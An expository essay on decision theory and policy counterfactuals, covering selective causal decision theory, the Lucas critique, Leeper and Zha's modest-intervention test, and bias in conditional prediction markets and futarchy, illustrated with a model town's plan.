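Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, agree with Ahmed about the bets but want to keep most of causal decision theory. Their main example is Simone, who is certain that the laws of nature are deterministic. She can bet on *H*, a proposition about the past that she thinks is 99% likely. She wins a car worth $10,000 if *H* is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that *H*, together with the laws, determines that she won't bet. If the probability of *H* is held fixed at 99%, the bet is worth about $9,900, but she could take it and win only by breaking a law. If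 she bets and the laws hold, *H* is false and she loses $10.

They accept that Simone *would* win the car if she bet and *H* were true. They think that this counterfactual is true but gives her no reason to bet. Their *selective causal decision theory* has three steps:

1. Cross out every combination of an act and a state of the world that would certainly break a law of nature.
2. For each act, rescale the probabilities of the states that remain so that they add up to 1.
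3. Choose the act with the highest expected value on those probabilities.

For Suzie, the first step crosses out the combinations of Bet 1 with *P* true and Bet 2 with *P* false. This leaves a loss of $1 for Bet 1 and a gain of $1 for Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem, an ordinary predictor can be wrong without violating a law of nature, so the first step crosses out nothing and the player still takes both boxes.

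Some causal decision theorists have a simpler defence, which is that Suzie faces no real decision. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that she can't consistently regard both bets as open to her. James Joyce argues more cautiously that if each possible state already settles the act, then thinking about the states is a way of finding out what she will do and not a way of choosing. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case where each state rules out only one of three acts:

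| | *P* (rules out the first act) | *Q* (rules out the second) | *R* (rules out the third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second act | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Third act | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Every state leaves two acts open, so there is a real choice. The first act looks attractive only because of the payoff of 100, which nobody can get without breaking a law. If we cross out the forbidden combinations, the first act is worth 0 and each of the others is worth 10. This is a strong reply to the claim that decision theorists can ignore such cases.

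Sandgren and Williamson's own theory faces a difficulty when Suzie is only 99% sure that earlier events determine her choice. If she may cross out only what is certainly impossible, she can cross out nothing, and the advice reverts to Bet 1 after only a tiny loss of confidence. If high confidence is enough, Sandgren and Williamson leave open how high it must be. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that the theory can recommend taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem, as they had hoped it would.

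Another way out is to evaluate the counterfactuals differently. If the past would have been slightly different had Suzie chosen differently, as Dorr believes, then *P* would have been false if she had taken Bet 1. She can then choose Bet 2 by asking only what would happen. Brian Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* defends judging acts by what would happen if one performed them, even where the act wouldn't *cause* the difference. But the slight difference in the past that Dorr accepts still gives the leader no reason to expect support after a decree.

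Ordinary advice about plans rarely raises the problem, because nobody knows which arrangement of the world yesterday would lead to which vote, and the plan's benefits don't depend on that arrangement. In these cases, Sandgren and Williamson's theory agrees with the standard one. The town model is a partial exception, because it is deterministic and the asker knows every background value. If she treated the equation for adoption as an unbreakable law, she would have to rule out adoption and would have no figure to give. But that equation describes how people in the town usually decide, and they could decide otherwise. She can avoid the difficulty by advising someone whose choice the equations leave open, such as the leader, whose decree is a background variable.

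### When someone asks an adviser to ignore a fact

Sometimes an adviser has instructions to suppose that something didn't happen. In *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a juror in a murder trial. A journalist giving evidence mentions that the accused took part in a gang brawl. The judge tells the jury to act as if he hadn't, because the conviction is too old to count. Armstrong considers four ways to obey:

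- Set the brawl to "didn't happen", ignore its causes, and keep everything the juror has heard. She then has to explain why the journalist and the judge mentioned it. A conspiracy against the accused would explain it, and would also suggest that he is innocent.
- Suppose that there was no brawl, but keep its causes connected to it. Now she also has to explain his gang tattoo.
- Imagine the nearest world without the brawl, in which nobody mentioned it and he had no tattoo, and judge him on the remaining evidence.
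- Reason as an ordinary juror who had never known about the brawl. This suits someone who knows too much to imagine it away, such as an old friend of the accused.

The first two could lead to an acquittal because of a conspiracy that nobody believes in. (The first differs slightly from Pearl's method, which would remove the journalist's remark along with the brawl that caused it.) Armstrong concludes that the right choice depends on why someone asked for the supposition. The judge wanted a fair trial, so the juror should leave the brawl out of her assessment without inventing a story to explain its absence.

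The same kind of instruction could change what the town's adviser recommends. Suppose a court annuls the vote because officials announced it too late, and orders her to proceed as if the town had not rejected the plan. Launching the plan now would cost an extra 1. If she disregards the vote, the chance of public support returns to 0.3 and the plan gains only 0.2 on average before the launch cost, so she advises against it. If she instead imagines that the town voted in favour, the chance of support rises to 0.75 and the plan gains about 6.5 before that cost, so she recommends it. The court annulled the vote for a procedural fault and took no view on the plan's popularity, so she should disregard the vote. If the court allowed her to use what the vote had revealed about public opinion, she would advise against the plan more firmly, because she would know it would lose 4 even before the launch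 cost.

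## When the public reacts to an unexplained decision

People in a real town would surely ask why it had adopted an unpopular plan, and the figure of −4 for such a plan leaves this out. When we set a decision directly, we give it no cause. But the people who have to live with the decision don't know that, and their attempts to explain it can have further consequences.

Stuart Armstrong, who devised the example of the juror, ran into this problem while designing safeguards for AI systems. Some of his proposals need an AI system to work out what would happen if the signal to turn it on never arrived, which has a tiny probability, ε. He worried that people in that alternative history would not behave sensibly. They might conclude from such an improbable event that all their models of the world were wrong, or they might feel embarrassed and turn the system on again.

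His solution was to put an ordinary fault in front of the rare one. The signal first has to pass a stage that blocks it 1% of the time, and people can't tell which stage blocked it. If ε is one in a million, people who find that the signal failed will be about 99.99% sure that the ordinary fault caused it. They will react as they would to any one-in-a-hundred mishap, and they may have planned for it. The AI system can tell the two faults apart, so it can still reason about the rare one.

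This works because the explanation that people settle on is harmless. In the town, the likeliest explanation for an unpopular plan is alarming.

### What the residents would think

Suppose the council decides for the town and hears about emergencies before the residents do. The residents know that the public doesn't support the plan and how the council usually decides. They then learn that the council has adopted the plan. In the original table, about 69% of towns that adopt the plan without public support have an emergency, so the residents will think there probably is one, although there isn't. If they stock up on food and stay at home, the town's welfare is 3 lower, at −7 instead of −4.

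If the leader had publicly decreed the plan, the residents would have had an explanation for the decision. The chance of an emergency would have stayed at 10%, nobody would have stocked up, and welfare would have been −4. So a decree and a direct change to the decision no longer lead to the same welfare once people react to what they can see.

Pearl's method can handle the public's reaction as long as the model has equations for the residents' suspicions and precautions, which are effects of the decision. We delete the equation for the council's decision, but the residents still believe it holds and use it to infer the decision's usual causes. We therefore have to predict their backtracking even if we don't backtrack ourselves.

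### The Lucas critique

Central banks have the same problem whenever they change interest rates, because firms and households want to know what the change tells them about future rates. Suppose that a country's output depends on this year's interest rate and on the rate people expect next year:

*y* = −(*i* + *i*ᵉ).

Here *y* is output, *i* is this year's rate and *i*ᵉ is the rate people expect next year, all measured as differences from their normal levels. (The numbers are again invented.)

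If the central bank has always halved any rise after a year, people's expected rate *i*ᵉ is half of *i*, and *y* = −1.5*i* in the data. The figure of 1.5 depends on the bank's old habits as well as on how people respond to interest rates. If the bank adopted a new policy of keeping rates up for two years, people who understood it would expect the rate to stay at *i*, so *i*ᵉ would equal *i* and output would fall by 2 for each point on the interest rate. An economist who used the 1.5 figure to advise the bank on this policy would underestimate the fall. If the bank instead promised to reverse every rise within a year, output would fall by only 1.

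This is the *Lucas critique*, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 objection to the models governments then used to compare policies. In Pearl's terms, the relation between *y* and *i* in the data isn't autonomous, because it stops holding when someone changes the policy.

In an interview with the Richmond Fed, the economist Eric Leeper described two poor responses to Lucas. Some economists concluded that they couldn't analyse policy at all with models fitted to past data. Others built new models from assumptions about individual behaviour and went back to fine-tuning the economy. Leeper thought it more constructive to ask which parts of a model we can still trust after an unexpected change in policy.

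### Modest interventions

Leeper and Zha (2002), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, proposed a test for this. They start with a model fitted to past data, which splits policy into a predictable part and random *policy surprises*. To impose a different path of interest rates, an adviser works out the surprises that would produce it and then projects their effects, assuming that the public's beliefs about how the bank behaves don't change. Leeper and Zha call these the *direct effects*. If the surprises lead people to think the bank now behaves differently, there are also *expectations-formation effects*, which the projection leaves out.

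The adviser can't observe people's beliefs, but she can check whether the projected effects are unusually large compared with those of past surprises. Let *e*₁ to *e*ₙ be the surprises, measured in standard deviations, and let *c*₁ to *c*ₙ be the effect that each would have, per standard deviation, on output (or prices) at the end of the forecast. The test statistic is

*M* = (*c*₁*e*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*e*ₙ) / √(*c*₁² + … + *c*ₙ²).

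An intervention is *modest* if *M* is between −2 and 2.

Four equally weighted surprises of one standard deviation, all in the same direction, add up to 4. Four ordinary surprises would partly cancel out, and their sum would have a standard deviation of √4, or 2. *M* is therefore 4/2 = 2, and the intervention just fails the test. Any difference in the weights would let it pass. If each surprise counted half as much as the next, for example, *M* would be about 1.6. With equal weights but alternating directions, *M* would be 0.

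With equal weights, *n* surprises of size *k* in the same direction give an *M* of *k*√*n*, so small surprises can fail the test if they continue long enough. Forty-eight monthly surprises of two thirds of a standard deviation give an *M* of about 4.6. Leeper and Zha simulated this case in an invented economy and got 4.53 for prices and 3.45 for output, where the effects of older surprises have faded.

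In the simulation, the central bank switches at random between two regimes, with money growing by about 3% a year in one and 13% in the other. People see how fast money is growing but have to infer the regime. They begin 98% sure that the bank is in the low-growth regime, but after 48 months of small expansions they are only 4% sure. The direct effects of the expansions raise output, but the change in beliefs lowers it by nearly 4%, cancelling almost all of the gain. An adviser who considered only the direct effects would have wrongly predicted a boom.

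Some of their other cases show where the test goes wrong. The figures are for output after four years, in standard deviations of the direct effects:

| Monthly surprises | *M* | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 8 for 4 months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 2/3 for 48 months, with similar regimes | 3.32 | −0.06 |
| 0.2 for 48 months, when people already expect high growth | 1.04 | −2.01 |

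The burst of four huge surprises adds up to as much as the 48 small ones, but it does little lasting damage to the forecast because people return to their old beliefs once it ends. In the third row, where the regimes have money growth of 6.4% and 9.4%, the test raises a false alarm, because people's beliefs don't change. The last row is more worrying, because the intervention passes the test even though the change in beliefs matters more than the policy itself. Leeper and Zha consider this situation unusual and suggest checking recent surprises for signs that people might already have changed their beliefs.

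### The Federal Reserve in the 1990s

Leeper and Zha applied the test to monthly U.S. data from 1959 to 1998. In September 1990, the Federal Reserve's main interest rate was 8.2%. Holding it there for four years would have required larger and larger surprises, averaging more than two standard deviations in the final year. *M* was −7.09 for output and −4.51 for prices, so an adviser should not have trusted the model's forecast for that policy.

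A modest intervention can still have large effects, as a shorter period of tight policy shows. Suppose the Federal Reserve had raised the rate by half a point in October 1990 and by another quarter point for the following three months. *M* was −0.69 for output and −1.49 for prices, so this policy counted as modest. According to the model, the chance of a recession in 1991 was 53% under this policy and 27% under the path that rates actually took. The chance of low inflation in 1992 was 67% instead of 47%.

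This result depends heavily on the four-year horizon. The tighter policy needed surprises of 2.3, 1.7, 1.0 and 0.9 standard deviations, which add up to 5.9. With equal weights, *M* would be about 3 over the four months in which they occur, but only 0.85 over 48 months, because the comparison then includes 44 months of ordinary surprises that haven't happened yet. People would have been reacting during those first few months. Leeper and Zha accept that the test is less reassuring for anyone interested in very short horizons.

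They also checked whether people might already have changed their beliefs before the Federal Reserve raised rates in 1994. The surprises of the previous four years gave an *M* of −1.96 for output and 1.94 for unemployment, barely within the limits. They still trusted their forecasts for 1994, partly because the economy's estimated responses to policy had been stable. This seems reasonable, but the test alone didn't settle whether beliefs had changed.

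Leeper and Zha left out announcements, which can change people's expectations before the bank has done anything. Harrison (2014) applied their approach to announced paths for interest rates and argued that a forecast is reliable only if the announcement is unlikely to change people's beliefs about how the bank conducts policy. But many people who propose a plan *want* to change those beliefs, so an intervention that nobody notices is the wrong one for them to study.

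### A change that people understand

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, developed a method for changes of this kind. They ask what would happen under a different policy *rule*, meaning a formula for setting policy in response to the economy, if the public perfectly understood the change. Wolf, in *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*, gives the example of asking what would have happened if the Federal Reserve had followed a simple Taylor rule after 2021. (A Taylor rule sets the interest rate according to inflation and output.)

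In the interest-rate equation, output depends on whether people understand the bank's plan. Suppose the bank keeps its rate one point above normal for two years, and people expect any unannounced rise to last only a year. If the bank surprises them in both years, output is 1 below normal each year. If it announces the whole path at the start and people believe it, output is 2 below normal in the first year and 1 below in the second. The interest rates are the same in both cases, but people who expect the second year's high rate spend less in the first year.

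An economist can find the second answer without knowing the equation, provided that history has supplied the right evidence:

| Past event | Rates in years 1 and 2 | Output in years 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced one-year rise | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Rise announced a year ahead | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Sum of the two | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |

McKay and Wolf prove that this kind of addition works for a large family of economic models. Their method combines surprises about present and future policy, all occurring at the start, so that the new rule holds both in fact and in people's expectations. An older method by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha instead uses a new surprise in each period, so the new rule holds in fact, but nobody expects it to hold in the next period.

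An exact answer needs evidence about surprises at every future date, which nobody has. McKay and Wolf studied how the American economy would have responded to a shock that discouraged investment under several different policy rules. They used two well-known series of past interest-rate surprises to approximate each rule as closely as they could. They approximated a Taylor-type rule well, but they couldn't reproduce a policy of fixed interest rates, because rates still fell too much in their closest approximation.

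One of the method's two main assumptions is that the effects are linear, so a change twice as large has twice the effect whatever state the economy is in. McKay and Wolf therefore recommend the method for comparing ways of responding to booms and slumps, but not for policies that alter the economy's long-run position, such as a new inflation target.

The other assumption is that people care only about the expected path of policy, not the reasons for it. This fails when the policymaker knows something that the public doesn't. People may take a sudden rise in interest rates as a sign that the central bank has seen bad inflation figures, just as the town's residents take an unpopular plan as a sign of an emergency. Two councils could announce the same plan for the same number of years and get different reactions because only one explained its reasons. The assumption may be roughly right for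 a central bank that publishes its forecasts, but it is clearly wrong for a town that suddenly adopts a plan most people oppose.

### More recent evidence

In *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) find that past surprises mostly provide evidence about fairly short-lived changes in interest rates. Two of their applications examine how much the Federal Reserve could have stabilised the economy after the war, and how the Great Recession would have gone if interest rates could have fallen below zero. In both, the answers from data alone were close to those that also used an economic model, because both questions mainly concerned policy in the near future.

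The inflation that began in 2021, by contrast, looked likely to last, so the effects of promises about distant interest rates became important, and there is little data on those effects. In standard models, the Federal Reserve could have reduced inflation at once by promising higher rates later, with little or no short-run loss of output. In models where firms give less weight to the distant future when they set prices, the same promise would have been ineffective. Both kinds of model fit the evidence on short-lived changes, so we can't use that evidence to decide which answer is right.

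An adviser who has seen only brief trials of a plan is in the same position. The trials may accurately show how people act when they expect the plan to end soon, but not how they would act if they expected it to last.

Past surprises can also mislead because policy changes tend to come in sequences. *Control VAR* (2025) warns that a surprise may carry news about later policy that would have happened anyway, so its measured effect includes the effects of that later policy. The paper separates the two effects, much as one might split the fall of 1.5 in the earlier example into 1 for this year's rate and 0.5 for the rate people expect next year.

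The best policy can depend on whether a central bank surprises people or announces its plan. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, calculated the best path for American interest rates in 2006 and 2007, given what was known at the end of 2005. When they treated their estimates as exact, the recommended path was much tighter than actual policy if each step came as a surprise, but it changed shape and sign if the central bank announced the path in advance. When they allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, the advice was steadier, with some tightening first and some easing later in both cases. They also found that the surprises would have had to be large for several quarters in a row, so it is hard to believe that people would have kept being surprised.

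### One decision or a lasting plan

"Adopting a plan" usually means making a change that people know about and expect to last. A council that adopts a five-year plan tells residents what it is going to do, and often needs them to prepare for it. To suppose that it had adopted the plan, we should replace the equation for its later decisions too, and assume that residents know about the change. Changing a single vote and then letting the council decide as it did before is more like an unannounced rise in interest rates. That would be appropriate for a one-off payment, or for a vote that everyone regarded as a fluke.

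A lasting plan need not be permanent. Leeper and Zha discuss an objection that Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon made to Lucas's own examples. In those examples, the government changes its policy once and the public assumes that it never will again, but people who have just seen a policy change know that policies can change. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, explains the inconsistency by distinguishing counterfactuals from forecasts. An economist can suppose that a policy is permanent, but the people affected by it have to forecast whether it will be.

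In the interest-rate example, let *p* be the probability people assign to the rise lasting into a second year. Output in the first year is then −(1 + *p*). It is −1 if they are sure the rise is temporary, −2 if they are sure it will last, and −1.5 if they think the chances are even.

The same doubt could decide whether the town's plan succeeds. Adopting it was worthwhile only if the probability that people would do their part was above 2/7. Residents who expect the next council to repeal the plan have little reason to make an effort now, even if they like it. If nobody supports the plan, they have good reason to expect a repeal. Someone who asks what would happen if the plan lasted, while holding public support at 0, therefore has to suppose something else that would make people believe it will last, such as a binding contract or a leader with many years left in office.

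## What conditional markets say about adopting a plan

Knowledge about a plan's prospects is often scattered among thousands of people, and betting is one way to combine it. In a conditional market, traders bet on an outcome, and the organiser refunds all bets unless a stated decision is made. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using these markets to advise decisions. An organisation runs one market for each option and compares the prices. Hanson calls this *futarchy* when a government does it. Voters choose how to measure welfare, and the government adopts the policies for which market prices imply higher welfare.

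Hanson's *Conditional Markets*, slides for a 2002 talk, shows how to build a conditional market without refunds. For $1, a trader gets two claims, one paying $1 if a government moves its troops and one paying $1 if it doesn't. Traders can then swap the first claim for claims that pay $1 if the troops move *and* war follows. If a claim on both events costs a fifth as much as a claim on the troop movement alone, traders estimate a 20% chance of war given that the troops move.

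### What the price includes

Suppose that traders know the town's equations and the chances of support, emergency and decree, but not which of them are present. One contract pays $30 plus $1 for each point of welfare (the $30 keeps the payment from being negative), and the organiser refunds it unless the town adopts the plan. A trader who pays *x* can expect to gain

Pr(adopted) × (30 + average welfare given adoption − *x*).

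She breaks even when *x* is $30 plus average welfare given adoption, however likely adoption is. The price should therefore be $31.48. A matching contract for rejection should cost $30, since welfare is 0 in every town that rejects the plan. Leaving out the $30, we can compare these prices with the results of setting the choice at random:

| | Adopted | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional markets | 1.48 | 0 | 1.48 |
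| Choice set at random | −1.8 | −2.0 | 0.2 |
| Conditional markets, if adopting costs 1 more | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Choice set at random, if adopting costs 1 more | −2.8 | −2.0 | −0.8 |

With the extra cost, the adoption price is higher than the rejection price even though the plan would lower welfare on average. The adoption price is too high as an estimate of what the plan would do in a typical town, because adopting towns have public support about 75% of the time instead of 30%, which adds 6.3. They also have more emergencies, which subtracts 3.0. The rejection price is 2.0 too high because towns in an emergency never reject the plan.

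The traders have made no mistake, since 1.48 is the figure the bank forecaster needed and the one backtracking gives with a stability of 0. But the difference between the two prices isn't the plan's effect.

The blogger Dynomight illustrates the problem with a company whose board is considering dismissing its chief executive. Traders bet on the share price in six months in two markets, one that counts only if the board dismisses him and one that counts only if he stays. Suppose he is slightly worse than his likely replacement, but there are rumours that the chair hates him and would damage the company to hurt him. A dismissal would make the rumours more credible, so traders would pay less for shares in the market that assumes one, even though replacing him would itself help the company.

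Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shares are worth $100 if the chief executive stays and that a new one would add $2. There is a 10% chance that the chair is vindictive. If she is, she will certainly dismiss him and will also do $30 of damage in other ways. If she isn't, the chance of a dismissal is 20%. Given a dismissal, the chance that she is vindictive rises to about 36%, and the shares are worth about $91. The price conditional on dismissal is therefore about $9 lower than the price conditional on his staying, even though dismissing him would itself add $2.

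In that case the chair knew something that the traders didn't, but the problem can arise without private information. In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, Anders_H (2015) imagines an American election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, in which voters want to know who would make a North Korean nuclear attack less likely. Everyone knows that there are seven equally likely states of the world. In each state, whether the attack happens doesn't depend on who wins.

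| North Korea's leader | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in power | 2 states, 1 with an attack | 2 states, 1 with an attack |
| Overthrown | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |

If someone could impose the winner, the chance of an attack would be 2/7 either way. But there is an attack in one of the three states where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins, so the markets put the chance at 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins, which seems to favour Bush. The chances differ only because Bush wins more often when the leader has been overthrown.

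Anders_H considers running separate markets for each fate of the leader and then averaging them, as a statistician would adjust for a common cause. With ten such yes-or-no causes, each candidate would need 1,024 markets, and the organiser would have to cancel nearly all of them. One commenter points out that far fewer markets are needed when few of the causes are linked. In the town, this method recovers the −1.8 for adoption but not the −2.0 for rejection, because there are no rejections during emergencies to bet on.

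### Letting the prices decide

Anders_H thought one other remedy would work in theory. Voters could commit in advance to electing whichever candidate the prices favoured. Only the prices could then influence the choice, so the choice couldn't reveal anything else.

Dynomight argued in 2025 that this doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth $0.40. If someone will scan the coin after the sale and refund the buyer unless heads is more likely than tails, the contract is worth $0.60, because the bet goes ahead only if the coin has the 60% chance. The buyer still thinks the chance of heads is 40%. Now suppose there is no scan, and the bet goes ahead only if the market price is above $0.50. If other traders may know more about the coin than the buyer does, she again has a reason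 to pay more than $0.40.

This can also give the worse of two options the higher price. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B lands either always heads or always tails, with a 59% chance that it is the heads kind. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund the bets on the other. If traders may discover which kind coin B is before the market closes, a buyer risks little by paying $0.90 for a bet on coin B landing heads. If it always lands heads, she makes $0.10. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips coin A instead, and she gets her money back.

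Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction-market site Manifold, ran this as a real market, in which he would reveal coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, traders soon pushed coin B to 90%. Another user added derivative markets on the two coins to correct the discrepancy, but it remained. Dynomight had correctly predicted the early prices, but acknowledged that the closing prices did reflect what each coin would do.

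The same thing would happen in the town if it promised to follow the prices and gave up its usual way of deciding. Suppose adopting the plan costs the extra 1. If traders learn nothing before the close, the final prices are −2.8 for adoption and −2.0 for rejection, and the town rightly rejects the plan. Now suppose a poll shortly before the close will reveal whether the public supports the plan. Traders know that the town will adopt it only if the poll is favourable, so before the poll they price adoption at −2 + 14 − 5 = 7 and rejection at −2. The town still makes the right decision after the poll, but anyone who followed the pre-poll prices would have adopted a plan that is on average 0.8 worse than rejection.

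Dynomight therefore proposed a second version in which nobody knows when the market will close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market at once, a 2 reveals coin B's nature, and any other number changes nothing. The market is as likely to close before the secret comes out as after. If coin B is the more expensive one, an early close means that the organiser flips it, so a contract at price *U* breaks even when

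½(0.59 − *U*) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − *U*) = 0.

This gives a price of about $0.74, and closing the market early selects the worse coin. The harm is only one percentage point here, but by the same calculation a coin B with a 45% chance of heads would trade at $0.62 and still be chosen over coin A.

### The impossibility result

Dynomight offers a proof that changing the payment rule couldn't make traders bid what they believe. The proof covers any rule that bases a trader's payment on the price *x* she paid, the final price *y* and the outcome *z*, as long as she gets *x* back when *y* is below a cutoff *c*.

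Suppose two traders disagree only about what the outcome would be if the option went ahead after the market closed below the cutoff. For example, both think that there is a 30% chance of a high price, and that the coin would then land heads 80% of the time. If the option went ahead after a low price, one thinks the chance of heads would be 10% and the other thinks it would be 40%. Their overall estimates for heads are 31% and 52%. But both get a refund if the price is low, which is the only case where they disagree, so they expect the same payments under every possible rule. Therefore, no rule can make both of them reveal their overall estimates.

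The original proof assumed only that the traders agreed on the average outcome after a high price. A reader pointed out that payments might depend on more than the average, so Dynomight strengthened the assumption. The corrected proof is valid, but it concerns how accurately a single market can measure a trader's belief. A council needs less than that, since it only has to pick the better option and can compare two markets. Dynomight uses the two-coin example, not the theorem, to show that the markets can also rank the options wrongly.

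Commenters objected that the argument about the coins depends on somebody else doing the research. Suppose a trader thinks a coin is 40% likely to land heads, but accidentally bids its price up from $0.40 to $0.51 five minutes before the close. She can't take the high price as evidence that somebody has discovered a good coin, because she caused it herself, so she should sell. A trader whose own bid would make an option win has to ask what that option would do. Dynomight accepts that the last bidder has a reason to be honest, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last moment to bid. This seems to limit the objection, because the last bidder's honesty protects the final decision better than it protects the prices people read beforehand.

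A payment rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster gets the highest average payment only by reporting her true beliefs. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's 2010 proof that no symmetric rule achieves even a weaker version of this when the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates a 2011 theorem by Chen and colleagues: a decision market is strictly proper if and only if the decision is random and every option has some chance of being chosen.

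That theorem suggests a remedy, in which the organiser scales up the payments on unlikely options. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) attributes this correction to later work by Chen and colleagues. For instance, if the town takes an option only 5% of the time, bets on it count 20 times as much when it does. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that a forecaster then expects the same payoff as if each option had its own ordinary market. To get honest forecasts this way, though, the town must sometimes choose an option it expects to be worse.

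### Hanson's remedies

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both coin markets give badly biased prices and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. He says the bias arises because somebody decides using information that comes out after traders set the price. He says he has discussed this *decision selection bias* since 1999, and thinks organisers can usually avoid it.

One of his remedies is to let the people who will make the decision, or anyone with access to what they know, trade in the market. Suppose insiders in the town trade until prices reflect that there is no support and no emergency. Only a decree could then lead to adoption, so the prices are −4 for adoption and 0 for rejection, or −5 and 0 with the extra cost, and adopting the plan is correctly priced as worse than rejecting it. If the insiders' trades reveal an emergency, however, the town is certain to adopt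 the plan, and the rejection market has no possible outcome to price. It is also easier to get a board of directors to trade on what it knows than to get thousands of referendum voters to do so.

Hanson would also fix and announce the moment of decision, so that traders needn't worry that the decision-maker will learn something later. When nobody can know the moment in advance, as in the second coin market, he would hold a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option. If the organiser can wait until coin B's nature is known, waiting gives a 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 84% chance of heads, better than flipping either coin now.

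The newsletter article doubts that the coin markets have much to do with government, because they need known odds, a secret that somebody will reveal before the close, and a decision that follows mechanically from the prices. It compares them to gerrymandering, which is a reason to design elections carefully but doesn't make representative government worthless. However, information about a public plan often arrives between the first bets and the decision, through polls, consultations and leaked reports.

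The article also describes a more successful test, in which a Manifold user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against a market. Tumbles secretly chose each move before trading opened, and the market played the option with the highest price. The market won 4–3, but this is very weak evidence because a player choosing at random would have had an even chance of winning the match.

It is harder to say how often the bias reverses the advice. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson draws a worst case, in which a board knows exactly what the shares would be worth with and without the chief executive, while traders know only that the two values, plotted on a graph, lie somewhere in an oval. The prices then point to keeping him, even though the traders' information supports dismissing him. For most other shapes Hanson plots, the prices point to the right decision. His example and the town's numbers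 are both invented, so neither shows how common the problem would be in practice.

### What random rejection recovers

Hanson has long suggested another remedy, making some decisions at random. In one version, a government rolls two dice, and if both show 1, it flips a coin to decide whether to change its policy. Traders bet only on what would follow in those cases. In the town, these bets would be worth −2.8 for adoption and −2.0 for rejection with the extra cost, the same as under the intervention reading before the vote.

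Random adoption could be expensive, so Hanson later proposed randomly rejecting about 5% of the plans the system would otherwise have accepted. A reader of his post asked whether the market would need to be conditional on the decision being random. In the town example, it clearly would. About 40% of towns would adopt the plan, so random rejections make up 2% of all cases and ordinary rejections about 60%. If one contract covers both, its price moves only from 0 to −0.16.

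A contract that counts only after a random rejection is worth −4.98, the average welfare of would-be adopters without the plan. The adoption price stays at 1.48, because removing a random 5% of adopters doesn't change the average of the rest. The plan therefore raises adopters' average welfare by 1.48 − (−4.98) = 6.46 before the extra cost. This is the *effect of treatment on the treated* that we found earlier with Pearl's method, and the town can now measure it without knowing its equations.

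It is much larger than the average effect of 0.2 because towns that would adopt the plan usually have the public support that makes it work:

| Towns | Share | Gain from the plan | Gain after the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would adopt | 40% | 6.46 | 5.46 |
| Would reject | 60% | −4 | −5 |
| All | 100% | 0.2 | −0.8 |

A national government considering a ban on the plan needs the figure from random rejections, because a ban affects only the towns that would have adopted the plan. Those towns would lose 5.46 each on average. Making the plan compulsory would affect only the towns that would have rejected it, and they would lose 5 each. The average of −0.8 is right for someone who has to choose for a town without knowing how that town would have chosen.

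The figure of 5.46 also applies if a council's usual procedure has just favoured the plan and the council is deciding whether to go ahead, as long as it knows nothing more about public support. If it learns that there is no public support, it should expect a loss of 5, even though its procedure favoured the plan.

Random rejection doesn't show how the plan would do in towns that turn it down. To learn that, some of those towns would have to adopt it at random. Hanson expects random rejections to do much less harm than random adoptions, but this town loses 5.46 on average from each random rejection and would lose 5 from each random adoption. The better a town's usual judgement, the more it loses by overruling its decisions at random. It would also be hard to tell residents who had waited years for a plan that it had passed and then been rejected by lottery.

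### Is futarchy parasitic?

According to a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, traders can create the bias themselves, even if the prices fully control the decision. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would waste money, but if traders believe a market would approve it only in a strong economy, they would pay more for contracts that count if the statue goes ahead. The higher price would then get it approved.

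For example, suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, each equally likely, and the statue lowers welfare by 5. If approval happens 80% of the time in good times and 20% in bad times, average welfare is 90 − 5 = 85 given approval and 60 given rejection. Conversely, traders would take approval of a bailout as a sign of a crisis, so their bets might prevent a useful rescue. The critique calls futarchy parasitic because traders profit from betting on the state of the economy while the bad policies harm the public.

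The critique claims that such a belief could sustain itself, leaving other traders no way to profit from correcting it. This seems too strong if prices alone determine the decision at a fixed moment and traders have nothing left to learn from it. They would then expect welfare to be 75 without the statue and 70 with it. If contracts conditional on rejection traded at only 60, a trader with enough money could buy them until their price passed 70. The statue would be rejected, her bets would stand, and contracts she bought for about 70 or less would be worth 75. The critique is more convincing when traders have scattered information that prices don't yet reflect, or when a government treats prices as advice and decides partly on other grounds, as the town does.

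The critique also gives reasons to doubt that random decisions would help. Suppose a coin toss decides 5% of cases but traders still bet on all of them. The chance of approval in good times then falls only from 80% to 78.5%, and the gap between the two prices in the statue example falls from 25 to 23.5. If only bets on the random cases count, traders have a reason to estimate the effect of the policy itself, but people who want a particular decision can manipulate the prices cheaply.

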